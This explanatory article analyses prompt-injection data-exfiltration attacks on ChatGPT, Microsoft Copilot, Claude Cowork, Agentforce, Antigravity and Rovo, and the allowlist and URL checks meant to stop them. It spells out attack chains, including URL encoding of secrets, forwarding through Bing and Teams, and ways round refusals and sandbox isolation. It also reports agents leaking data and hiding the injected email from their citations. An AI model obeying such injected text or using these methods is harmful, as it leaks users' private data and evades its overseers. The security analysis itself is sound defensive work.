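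OpenAI claims only that the check prevents the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. OpenAI does not promise that a page's content is trustworthy, that a site will not try to manipulate the user, that a page contains no harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in general. The guarantee also covers only quiet leaks, so data can still leave if the user reads the warning and opens the link anyway.

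How much the warning helps depends on the attack. With ShadowLeak, the user would have seen colleagues' names in the address. A ZombieAgent address ends in a single letter and looks harmless, although a user who had to approve nine in a row would probably wonder why. OpenAI's concern about false alarms also applies, because a page published an hour ago may not be in the index yet, and a private link to a shared document won't be. People who often open such pages will get used to the warning.

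### What a choice among public pages can carry

Rehberger called the new check "a significant improvement" that made attacks more complex, but wrote that leaking small amounts of information still seemed straightforward. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's own technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, points out that an attacker can use a separate address for each letter of the data.

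Those addresses now have to be in OpenAI's index, but they don't have to resemble the letters they stand for. Rehberger notes that anyone with a fairly large website or blog probably has 36 indexed pages already. The injected instructions could tell ChatGPT that a post about tomatoes stands for A and one about roses for B. The blog's owner would then read the secret from its ordinary visitor log. An attacker could also assign meanings to thousands of pages. By the formula used for Claude's links, a choice among N indexed pages carries up to log₂(N) bits, so 1,024 pages give up to 10 bits per request.

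The table shows the fewest requests that could identify three kinds of secret.

| Indexed pages | Bits per request | A day of the year | Any sixteen digits | Any 30 letters and hyphens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5.2 | 2 | 11 | 28 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

A large set of pages makes the attack harder, because the injected text has to explain what each page stands for and the model has to use that key without mistakes. Rehberger described these possibilities but did not test them on the new version of ChatGPT, so they show what the check permits in principle, not how often an attack would succeed.

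He also suggested reducing the leak by having ChatGPT keep a copy of each page for a few minutes or refuse to visit the same full address twice in one session. Either would disrupt simple spelling. For example, "hello" would lose its second L.

An attacker could get around a ban on repeat visits by using Babo's numbered addresses, which never need repeating. To send thirty characters, the attacker would then have to prepare 36 × 30 = 1,080 indexed pages instead of 36. But with a large set of pages, the ban hardly reduces how much data an attacker can send. Ten visits among 1,024 pages can convey 100 bits if repeats are allowed and about 99.9 bits if they are not.

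As with Claude's fetch tool, a limit on the total number of requests would reduce the leak more directly. In 2023 Rehberger suggested a similar limit for images, of one or a handful per response. But with 1,024 pages to choose from, even three requests can convey any of more than a billion values, enough for any nine-digit number, such as a US Social Security number.

### Leaks without a command to leak

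In the attacks so far, the model obeyed an instruction to send out private data. In November, *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model trained to refuse such instructions can still reveal information by choosing links that suit its task.

The researchers assumed an attacker who can add a link to a page that an agent visits. The link leads to the attacker's own site, which offers further reading on different topics. In their example, a user has asked why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The site offers the agent pages on clinical outcomes and biological mechanisms, and the agent picks biological mechanisms. The next page offers immune response and pathogenesis, and the agent picks immune response. The attacker has learned part of the question from two ordinary requests, neither of which contains any private text.

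When the agent had four links to choose from, the attacker's site received a request in 98.7 percent of trials, and 93.8 percent of those requests correctly identified what the agent was looking for. The researchers also tested other signals that an outsider can observe. They could identify the target from the number of requests 73.5 percent of the time, from their order 67.9 percent and from their timing 58.6 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. dyb had listed such signals as possible ways for data to leave Claude but had not tested them. These results show that the signals can work on real agents, though less reliably than a choice of links.

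The researchers then built a system that asks a series of such questions and adapts each one to the previous answer. They ran it on four agents, including OpenAI's programming agent Codex, with 500 questions from the website StackExchange. The system needed about 6.5 rounds per StackExchange question to reconstruct its concepts, and the reconstructions scored 0.89 on average on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrong concepts. Four existing defences, one of them a form of information-flow control, changed the score by less than 0.03.

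None of those four defences checks addresses against a public index. Such a check would make this attack harder, because the system designs its pages as it goes, and an attacker would have to prepare a fixed set in advance. With four links per page and six rounds, the attacker would need 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,460 pages, all of them indexed and on topics that suit the victim. The attack can leak a user's medical question, which can be very sensitive, but it is poorly suited to extracting a password, which has no connection with the topics an agent might want to read about.

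Liang and colleagues propose a defence that makes an agent's requests depend less on private data. The program downloads a fixed number of pages without regard to the user's private information, and the agent then chooses among the stored copies, where the attacker cannot observe it. This lowered the score for questions from 0.89 to 0.39 without adding work for the language model. However, the program has to download pages nobody needs, and a score of 0.39 means that a good deal of private information still leaks.

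### Where the check applies

Rehberger's last concern was that even a good check protects only the features that use it, and some developers at OpenAI may not know that it exists. The first version of url_safe, for example, did not cover the phone app.

By March 2026 OpenAI was calling its mechanism Safe Url and had applied it to pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, an agent that compiles long reports. OpenAI takes a similar approach in Canvas and ChatGPT Apps, where ChatGPT can build small working programs. Those programs run in a closed environment that is meant to detect unexpected communication and ask the user for consent. The index alone is not enough for searches, because a newly worded query will often match nothing on the public web. OpenAI says its general principle is to detect when information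 from the conversation is about to reach a third party and then either ask the user or block it, but does not explain how this works for searches.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* describes another way to leak data from ChatGPT, which used the environment where it runs code and did not depend on opening web pages. ChatGPT has an approved way to send data to outside services, called Actions, which shows the user the destination and the data and waits for permission. The hidden channel bypassed this approval step. A single malicious prompt could use it to leak a user's messages and uploaded files, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI closed the channel on 20 February 2026, about three weeks after its post on safe links, and there is no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

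OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting, for users who want stricter protection, that limits browsing to stored copies of pages so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An attacker who owns a thousand indexed pages therefore cannot see which of them ChatGPT reads. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that researchers had used a flaw in ChatGPT's preview of web code, since patched, to get chat data out with Lockdown Mode switched on.

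## Microsoft Copilot's repeated data leaks

Microsoft sells several AI assistants under the name Copilot, and researchers reported at least six sets of data leaks in them between January 2025 and August 2026. Microsoft has fixed at least five of the six. Some of the later attacks reused a weakness an earlier one had exposed, while others used abilities Copilot had gained since.

Two of the cases concern Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant. The other four concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies buy for their staff, or Copilot Cowork, an agent within Microsoft 365. Microsoft 365 Copilot can read whatever its user can read at work, including email, calendars, Teams chats and files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. The table lists the cases in the order researchers reported them to Microsoft, but gives the month of publication for the Cowork leak and SearchLeak.

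| Case | Product | Reported | Fixed | Way in | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | Email | Image address, forwarded by Teams |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | 31 August 2025 | By 13 January 2026 | Link | Opening a web page |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | Link | Opening a web page |
| Cowork file leak | Copilot Cowork | Published May 2026 | Unclear | Skill file | Images in messages to the user |
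| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Published June 2026 | By 15 June 2026 | Link | Image address, forwarded by Bing |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | Email | Bing, generated files, code interpreter |

### EchoLeak and Microsoft's layers of defence

Microsoft describes its protection against injected instructions as defence in depth, and according to CyberMaterial it repeated the phrase in its response to Reprompt. Defence in depth means using several imperfect barriers in a row, so that an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. In 2025 Microsoft's barriers were marks on outside text, a classifier, blocks on known leaks and user approval.

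EchoLeak got past the classifier and two of the blocks. Researchers at Aim Labs found it, and their head of research explained it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). The attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee didn't have to open it. When someone asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it retrieves passages that seem relevant from their mailbox and files. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with headings on ordinary office topics, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the same instructions under each one, so that a question about any of these topics could bring the email into Copilot's context.

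The classifier missed the email because the instructions in it seemed to be meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI. Colleagues send each other instructions all day, so a classifier that rejected every such email would be useless.

Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers. It writes those answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, where a link's address usually comes straight after its wording. Markdown also allows a short label there, with the address given further down, and Copilot's filter missed links written this way. It also missed images written this way, which a browser loads without a click.

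The remaining obstacle was the Content Security Policy, which let the browser load images only from approved sites. The researchers looked for an approved site that would forward a request. They found one in SharePoint, but the employee would first have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams service forwarded requests without that step. The browser requested the image from Teams, which then requested it from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the private data.

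The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far and any emails or files that Copilot had retrieved. The email also included an instruction to its reader never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot then left it out of the sources it cited.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by 11 June (Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Ravia printed the list of approved image sites, which included bing.com, but does not say what the fix changed.

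### Reprompt and CoSnitch in the consumer assistant

A web address can end in a parameter, a named value for the site to use. Copilot Personal had a parameter called q that filled in the user's question. The security company Varonis reported in *Reprompt* (2026) that Copilot ran any text in q as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could therefore put a prompt in a link to Microsoft's own site and wait for someone to click it.

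Marking outside text does little against this attack, because the attacker's instructions arrive in the user's prompt. A model trained to obey only its user might still follow those instructions.

In Varonis' demonstration, Copilot sent out the user's name, location and a summary of their last conversation by opening web addresses that contained them. Copilot usually opened an address only if given a plausible reason, so the researchers presented the task as a puzzle. It could also remove sensitive data from an address, but only for the first request. When the researchers told it to do everything twice, it removed a test phrase from the first address and left it in the second. The attacker's server could answer each request with a new question, so nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker would take. The leak continued after the user closed the tab.

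According to BeyondMachines, Varonis reported Reprompt on 31 August 2025. Windows Central (2026) says Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026. CyberMaterial describes the patch as new protections against the specific techniques used in Reprompt.

By then Varonis had already reported a similar attack in *CoSnitch* (2026). The q parameter only filled in the question, and a second, undocumented parameter made Copilot run it. The researchers learned about the second parameter by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically. In one refusal, Copilot named the parameter while describing the protections meant to disable it.

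CoSnitch reached further than Reprompt because it used Copilot's connectors to Gmail, Google Drive and other services. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. The injected prompt told Copilot to encode what it found, add the result to a web address and summarise the page at that address. The encoding could also hide a password from a filter meant to detect passwords. Another part of the attack did not need the link, because a web page wrote instructions into Copilot's memory.

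Microsoft had known about CoSnitch since December 2025, before it had finished fixing Reprompt. CoSnitch therefore does not appear to have been devised as a way around the fixes for Reprompt and SearchLeak, although Varonis published it after both, in August 2026. It is unclear why the January repair did not also cover CoSnitch, which had nearly the same way in and the same way out. Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch fully. Fame Systems reports a partial fix in February but does not say which part of the attack it stopped.

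The rule against invented addresses in Claude's web-fetch tool would have stopped both attacks as Varonis carried them out, because Copilot wrote the private data into the address. OpenAI had introduced a similar rule for ChatGPT by September 2025. Neither rule fully protects against this kind of link, because both companies trust addresses in the user's message, and here the attacker writes that message. The attacker could include one address for each letter and have the assistant spell out the data with them, as in ZombieAgent.

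Microsoft said CoSnitch did not affect enterprise customers, according to ThreatCluster's *CoSnitch Attack Exposes Microsoft Copilot Vulnerabilities* (2026). But Varonis says the attack takes data from enterprises. Both could be right if employees connect work accounts to the consumer assistant. An employer that had secured its own Microsoft 365 Copilot would then still be exposed.

### Copilot Cowork and the user's own inbox

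Cowork can carry out longer tasks with an employee's files and messages. Users can give it skills, which are files of instructions for doing particular jobs. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack in which the user uploads a skill with hidden instructions.

Cowork could send emails and Teams messages to its own user without asking for approval. These messages could leak data even though only the user received them, because they could include images from outside websites. When the user opened a message, their device requested the images from the attacker's server. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, points out that OneDrive can create download links that work without a login. Cowork could put such a link into an image address, and the attacker could then download the file.

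A limit on how much data an agent can send would offer little protection against this kind of leak. Paul needed about 30 requests to Claude's web-fetch tool to learn 30 characters. A download link is also short, but it can open a spreadsheet of any size.

The attack succeeded in five out of five trials, according to daily.dev, and PromptArmor reports a high success rate even with Claude Opus 4.7. Scheduled tasks add to the risk because nobody watches them run. Administrators can restrict downloads from SharePoint, but this also interferes with legitimate work. It is unclear whether Microsoft has closed the route.

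On 24 June 2026 PromptArmor reported another leak from Cowork, again through a malicious skill. It got around the network restrictions on the sandbox, the closed environment where Cowork runs code. The user had asked only for a comparison of two documents, and pressing the stop button did not stop the leak. Microsoft had mitigated this flaw by 19 August.

### SearchLeak's three links

The SearchLeak attack worked against the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the three weaknesses the attack chained together and explains why it needed all of them.

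One of them involves the Content Security Policy, which a website sends to the browser with a page. The browser refuses to load an image from any site the policy does not list, so a suitable policy would have stopped the leak from Maya's email assistant.

Suppose Maya's employer uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, and a website has just emailed her a login code in the subject line of a message. An attacker sends her a link to Copilot's search page, which is a genuine Microsoft address, so her company's link filter does not object. The attack then goes like this:

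1. Maya clicks the link. Copilot's search page has a q parameter like the one in Copilot Personal, and Copilot treats the text in it as instructions. It finds the email and starts writing an answer that includes an image, with the subject line in the image's address.
2. The answer appears on Maya's screen bit by bit. Microsoft has a safeguard that turns any web code in an answer into harmless text, but it runs only when the answer is complete. By then her browser has already read the code and requested the image.
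3. The image's address is on bing.com, which the Content Security Policy allows. It belongs to Bing's search-by-image service, which looks up a picture from an address that the user supplies. The supplied address is on the attacker's server and contains the subject line. Bing tries to fetch the picture, and the attacker reads Maya's login code in the server's log.

The browser followed the policy throughout. It checked the site it was about to contact, but the policy did not apply to what Bing's servers did afterwards. The policy's entry for Bing also covered every service on the domain, including one that fetches pages for anyone.

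Varonis demonstrated the attack with the title of an email, but Copilot could search everything the victim had permission to open, including salary records and acquisition plans. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, according to The Next Web.

### What closing one link achieves

Each of these three changes would have stopped SearchLeak:

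| Link closed | Effect on SearchLeak | What an attacker could try instead |
|---|---|---|
| Search parameter read as instructions | Copilot searches for the text and does nothing else | Instructions in an email, as in EchoLeak |
| Image loaded before the output is cleaned | The browser shows the image's code as text | Other content that makes the browser or a server send a request |
| Bing fetches the attacker's address | The request goes no further than Bing | Another approved service that fetches addresses, such as the one in Teams before its repair |

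In Schneier's terms, the three links are joined by AND, so removing any one breaks the chain. But each link is also one option among several:

leak = (search parameter OR email OR …) AND (early image OR …) AND (Bing OR Teams OR …)

Suppose an assistant gives an attacker three ways in, two ways to trigger a request and three approved services that forward it. If every combination works, the attacker can build 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 chains. Closing one way in leaves 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 of them. Closing all three forwarding services eliminates all 18, but attacks that need no forwarding service could remain.

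Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a real case of the table's middle row. A Copilot feature for building web pages removed ordinary image tags, but the researcher still loaded an outside picture by making it the page's background in a style sheet, which controls a page's appearance. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-24299, though the listing alone does not show that Microsoft has fixed it.

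Varonis recommends cleaning the output as the browser displays it, so that no uncleaned version gets through first, and treating every approved domain that fetches URLs on request as a possible route for leaking data. Either measure would break more attack chains than a fix for the q parameter. Varonis does not say which of the three links in this chain Microsoft closed.

### ReLeak

In the summer of 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now part of the security company Cato Networks, returned to Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three ways the team found to leak data, each starting with an email that the employee did not have to open. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions stopped none of them, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

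A later attack again put private data into an image address and had Bing pass it on. The security journalist Alexander Antipov compares it to SearchLeak, which needed a click (Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*). Cato reported the later attack six to ten weeks after Varonis published SearchLeak. Microsoft had either fixed a different step of SearchLeak and left Bing unchanged, or closed one path through Bing and missed another. In both cases, an attacker could replace the clicked link with an email and still get data out through Bing.

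Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The email made Copilot save a document containing a web address with private data in it. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and in Cato's tests they contacted that address one to eight minutes after the conversation ended. The employee did not have to open the document. A Content Security Policy in the browser could not have prevented the request because it came from Microsoft's servers.

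The last attack used the code interpreter, the environment where Copilot runs programs. Antipov notes that Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves this environment. The researchers got around the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server, without needing an image or an approved website.

Microsoft fixed the code interpreter flaw on 17 September, the generated-file flaw on 11 November and the Bing image leak on 15 November. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Bing image leak was the most similar of the three to an earlier flaw, and Microsoft fixed it last, at least 87 days after Cato reported it.

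Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. In Schneier's model, this reduces the work needed to try every remaining route. A repair that adds a week of work for a human researcher may add very little for someone using several agents.

### Which weaknesses came back

SearchLeak combined Reprompt's way in with the same type of way out as EchoLeak, using Bing in place of Teams. Varonis was surprised that Reprompt's way in still worked in the business product, which was supposed to have stronger safeguards. ReLeak's image attack then combined EchoLeak's way in with SearchLeak's way out. CoSnitch also shared its main features with Reprompt, but Microsoft knew about both before it had finished fixing the first.

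The Cowork file leak has less in common with the earlier attacks. Like many leaks, it used an image address, but it also relied on a new permission to send messages without approval. ReLeak's attacks through generated files and the code interpreter got in the same way as EchoLeak but sent data out through features that EchoLeak had not used. In all these cases, though, Copilot had all three of Willison's capabilities.

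The two groups call for different remedies. Microsoft could probably have prevented some of the repeats by fixing each route more thoroughly, for example by checking the q parameter in every Copilot product after Reprompt, or every approved image site after EchoLeak. Those checks would not have found the code interpreter's flaw. Faisal points out that each new ability, such as writing files or running code, gave data another way to leave, so even a vendor that repairs every known route has to start again with the next feature.

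Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Like Varonis, it sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in saying this. Still, Microsoft fixed what both companies reported, and none of their accounts describes an original attack chain working again after its fix. The fixes worked as designed, and attackers needed a different chain each time.

### Signs of real attacks

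Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and told Aim Labs that no customers were affected. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reports no known attacks using SearchLeak when Varonis published its findings. Varonis has seen no attacks that used CoSnitch and mentions none that used Reprompt. Cato knew of no attacks or affected customers when it published ReLeak. The five successful attacks on Cowork were PromptArmor's own tests.

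Some of these statements are better supported than others. An outside company cannot see most of Copilot's traffic, and Varonis says that CoSnitch's requests look exactly like Copilot's ordinary visits to web pages. Microsoft has more evidence because EchoLeak had to send its request through Teams and SearchLeak through Bing. In both cases, the attacker's web address, which contained the stolen data, passed through Microsoft's servers.

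## Lists of approved domains

SearchLeak got data past a browser that enforced its Content Security Policy, because the policy approved Bing and Bing would fetch an address on any site. A Content Security Policy is one kind of allowlist. Vendors also put allowlists in an agent's web browser, in the software that displays its answers, and in a proxy, a program that the agent's network traffic has to pass through. Each of these programs blocks requests to domains that aren't on its list.

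The method assumes that approved sites cannot pass data to an attacker and that every request is checked against the list. Between September 2025 and August 2026, researchers reported data leaks from four companies' products in which one of these assumptions was false.

### What a list does to an ordinary attack

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how an allowlist compares with other defences. They built an assistant that automatically previews any web page its user mentions, and ran it on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. The user always asked for a summary. The page contained an instruction, presented as a routine connectivity check, to send an API key from the assistant's context to the researchers' server.

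The researchers put the instruction in four different parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and had the assistant send the key whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. A request reached their server in 423 runs, or 88 percent. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the assistant's reply looked harmless, so checking its replies would not have caught them. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the assistant never contacted the server.

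Splitting the key made the attack less reliable. Averaged over the combinations, at least one request got through in 99 percent of runs when the assistant sent the whole key and in 77 percent when it sent pieces. But a four-character piece looks like ordinary technical data, and the share of runs in which the first request counted as leaking sensitive data fell from 96.7 to 26.3 percent. The paper gives an even lower figure, 15.8 percent, for the first three requests together, which is impossible by its own definition because a leak in the first request is also a leak in the first three. The size of the drop is therefore doubtful, but splitting a secret plausibly helps it get past filters that inspect one request at a time.

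The researchers then tested defences against one simple version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Agent tried to send the key | Key left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the developer's instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking outside text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of four domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious-looking addresses | 83.3% | 0% |

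With the allowlist, the agent tried to leak the key every time, but the program refused each attempt. The warning and the tags work only if the model acts on them. The program applies the allowlist just before the tool sends the request, so this protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

The allowlist's score of zero was almost guaranteed, because the researchers deliberately chose a server that was not on the list. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could use a hijacked legitimate site or a redirect on a trusted one. The block on suspicious addresses is weaker than its score suggests, because it looked for words such as "collect", which appeared in the researchers' own attack address. An attacker could rename the page to avoid those words.

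The 88 percent would probably be lower for a better model, and the setup favoured the attacker by placing the key in the context. Still, stronger models can fail as badly when the instructions come through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. One step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access could have stopped this, because the request came from the user and a classifier had nothing unusual to detect.

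### An approved site with the attacker's account on it

The Claude chat assistant can write and run code in a sandbox. In October 2025 the sandbox's default network setting was "Package managers only", which let Claude download software from a short list of sites. Rehberger noticed that the first entry on the list was api.anthropic.com, the address developers' programs use to access Claude.

That address also offers the Files API, which stores files for developers. The API key in a request determines whose account receives the file. In the attack that Embrace The Red describes, a document with hidden instructions made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it with the attacker's key, so it appeared in the attacker's account. One upload could hold 30 megabytes, more than a million times what Paul later extracted through links.

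The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then kept refusing, apparently because an API key in plain view looked suspicious. Encoding the key did not reliably prevent the refusals. Rehberger got past them by surrounding the upload with harmless code. He suggested that Anthropic make the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic had not closed the route when it released Claude Cowork in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same upload from a folder of property documents. White one-point text in a Word file disguised as a skill told Claude to upload the largest file, which contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in another test Opus 4.5 leaked customer records in the same way.

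TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine, the simulated computer in which Cowork runs code. Anthropic could not remove its own address, api.anthropic.com, from the list of approved domains, because Cowork needs it to work. Instead, it added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request to that address only if the request carries the session token Anthropic issued to that machine. The proxy therefore blocks requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic's servers could not easily have made this check, because a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer.

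With this repair, the check covers the account as well as the domain. Anthropic writes that it used to think of an allowlist as a filter on destinations and now regards each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain makes every function on it available to an attacker. Anthropic describes the fix for Cowork but does not say whether the chat assistant's sandbox, where Rehberger found the flaw, has the same check.

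Anthropic has applied the lesson to only one entry on the list. According to the security company Pluto Security, Cowork's proxy inspects traffic to Anthropic's API but passes encrypted traffic to GitHub and the package sites PyPI and npm without inspecting it, and people can publish on all three. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, which examines a similar list for Claude Code, warns that credentials could leave in an npm package or a GitHub gist, a short file that anyone can post. Such a leak would use Rehberger's method with an account on a different site, though neither company demonstrates one from Cowork.

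### An approved domain that had expired

Agentforce is Salesforce's AI agent for working with customer records. The security company Noma found a leak in Agentforce and named it ForcedLeak. According to Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a security forum as *ForcedLeak*, the attacker needed only a contact form on a company's website. The form's description field accepted 42,000 characters, enough for detailed instructions.

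When an employee later asked Agentforce to deal with the enquiry, the agent read the description, looked up the email addresses of other potential customers, and ended its answer with an image whose address contained them. Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have stopped the browser from loading that image, but it allowed every address under my-salesforce-cms.com. Salesforce had let that domain's registration lapse, and Noma had bought it for $5.

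Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the domain and, as Willison recounts, reviewed and corrected the rest of the policy. It also made a second control compulsory from 8 September. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that the Salesforce web app now replaces any address in an agent's answer with a placeholder unless the customer has listed it as trusted. This keeps the attacker's image address from reaching the browser and the attacker's link from reaching the user.

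The first repair corrected an entry in the list. The second added an earlier check and gave customers control of the list, but the system still accepts a destination because someone has approved it. If an approved domain lapses again and someone else registers it, the system will still treat it as approved.

The expired domain may not have been the only weak entry. The policy in Noma's report lists 22 domains, 15 of them with a wildcard that covers every subdomain. One wildcard covered amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage from Amazon, so an attacker might have been able to send data out without buying the expired domain. Noma did not test this, but Rehberger had exploited the same weakness in ChatGPT through Microsoft's windows.net. PromptArmor advises Salesforce's customers to avoid wildcards for any site that hosts content uploaded by the public.

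Administrators have to keep the list of approved domains up to date. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, they must add every outside domain their agents need, or the functions that rely on it stop working.

The list also covers only addresses in the agent's answers. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) records that in April 2026 another company, Capsule Security, showed that instructions in a public form could again make Agentforce leak company data. Salesforce fixed the specific scenario and made Agentforce ask for confirmation by default before email actions, according to the news site Claw Times. That response suggests the data could leave by email, which a list of trusted web addresses does not control. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025 it had added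 confirmation to ten named actions, including password resets and new support cases, but not to sending email.

### A public request log on the default list

Antigravity is Google's code editor with built-in AI agents that can open web pages in their own browser. An allowlist limits which sites that browser may visit. In November 2025, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reported that Google's default list included webhook.site, a service that gives anyone a web address and shows them every request sent to it. Developers use it for testing, but an attacker can use it to collect stolen data.

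In the demonstration, a developer asked the agent to follow an online guide that contained hidden instructions. The agent collected code and passwords, put them in a webhook.site address and had the browser open it. Antigravity's settings barred the agent from reading the password file, so it printed the file with a terminal command. Like some allowlists, the file restriction failed because it governed one tool but not another that could do the same job.

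PromptArmor did not report the flaw to Google beforehand, because Antigravity already warned new users that data could leak. There is little sign that Google has since removed webhook.site from the default list. Agentpedia, a site of guides to AI tools, says it was still there in March 2026. Removing it would correct the list but leave other ways for data to leak. PromptArmor had found three more leaks that did not use the browser, and in June Odson and Morris extracted a password from Antigravity through an image displayed in the chat (*Faking the Pipeline*, 2026).

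Some domains on an approved list are less safe than they look, and harder to spot than an obvious risk such as webhook.site. The email app Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, Google's address for shared documents. That domain also hosts Google Forms, and a form can store data that arrives in a web address, so an attacker could create a form and read whatever the victim's browser sent to it. Willison wrote in January 2026 that Superhuman quickly fixed the flaw.

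### A switch that left the tool in place

Rovo is an AI assistant for Atlassian's software, mainly the task tracker Jira and the document store Confluence. Administrators can turn off web search for a whole organisation. This setting is blunter than an allowlist, and an administrator who uses it might reasonably believe that Rovo can no longer contact outside websites.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* showed in August 2026 that Rovo could still leak data with web search turned off. The setting disabled searching but not the tool that opens search results. A user uploaded a document containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Following the hidden instructions, Rovo added the contents of tickets and Confluence pages to an attacker's web address and opened it. By then, Claude and ChatGPT both had a check for whether the AI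 had made up an address itself, but Rovo did not.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number. After two follow-ups went unanswered, it published on 5 August, with the flaw still unfixed. Three days later, The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a repair. Atlassian did fix a separate leak, which Varonis named RovoBlast, on 8 July. When the victim clicked a link, it loaded the attacker's instructions into Rovo, much as Reprompt did with Copilot. The attack sent the data out through Rovo's own browsing agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

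Administrators can block Rovo for particular apps. But according to The Hacker News, Rovo's chat stays available on a site with several Jira products as long as any one of them still allows it.

Claude Cowork has a similar gap. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that Cowork's web search and page-fetching tools bypass its network controls. Anthropic documents this, but an administrator who sets a strict allowlist for Cowork could easily miss it.

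### Corrected entries and changed checks

| Case | Why the control failed | Repair | What the repair changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Approved site accepted the attacker's key | Proxy accepts only the machine's own token | The check: account as well as domain |
| ForcedLeak | Approved domain had expired | Domain recovered, policy corrected, trusted addresses enforced | The entry, then where the check takes place |
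| Antigravity | Default list included a public request log | None confirmed | Nothing known |
| Rovo | Setting did not cover the tool that opens pages | None confirmed by 8 August 2026 | Nothing known |

Correcting an entry is quick and makes sense when the entry should never have been on the list. But data can still leave through any other approved site with a log, a form or an upload function. Anthropic's token check also covers functions Anthropic later adds to its API, as long as they send data only to the account that makes the request.

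Checking more than the domain does not always make a list stricter. The workplace search company Glean has a policy of keeping a link in an answer if a trusted tool returned it, the user supplied it, or it is on a trusted domain. Any one of these is enough, so a link that the model made up would pass if it led to a trusted domain, and the policy would not stop a leak like Superhuman's. OpenAI's comparison of exact addresses would stop such a link.

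### When a list removes the way out

An allowlist amounts to removing outside communication if every request the agent can cause is checked against the list and people who aren't entitled to the data can't learn anything from the requests it permits.

The first condition covers more than the agent's own tools. The browser that displays an answer can also send a request, and so can a server that processes a file the agent has saved. One of the ReLeak attacks used such a server. Rovo did not meet this condition, and Cowork does not meet it when its web tools are switched on.

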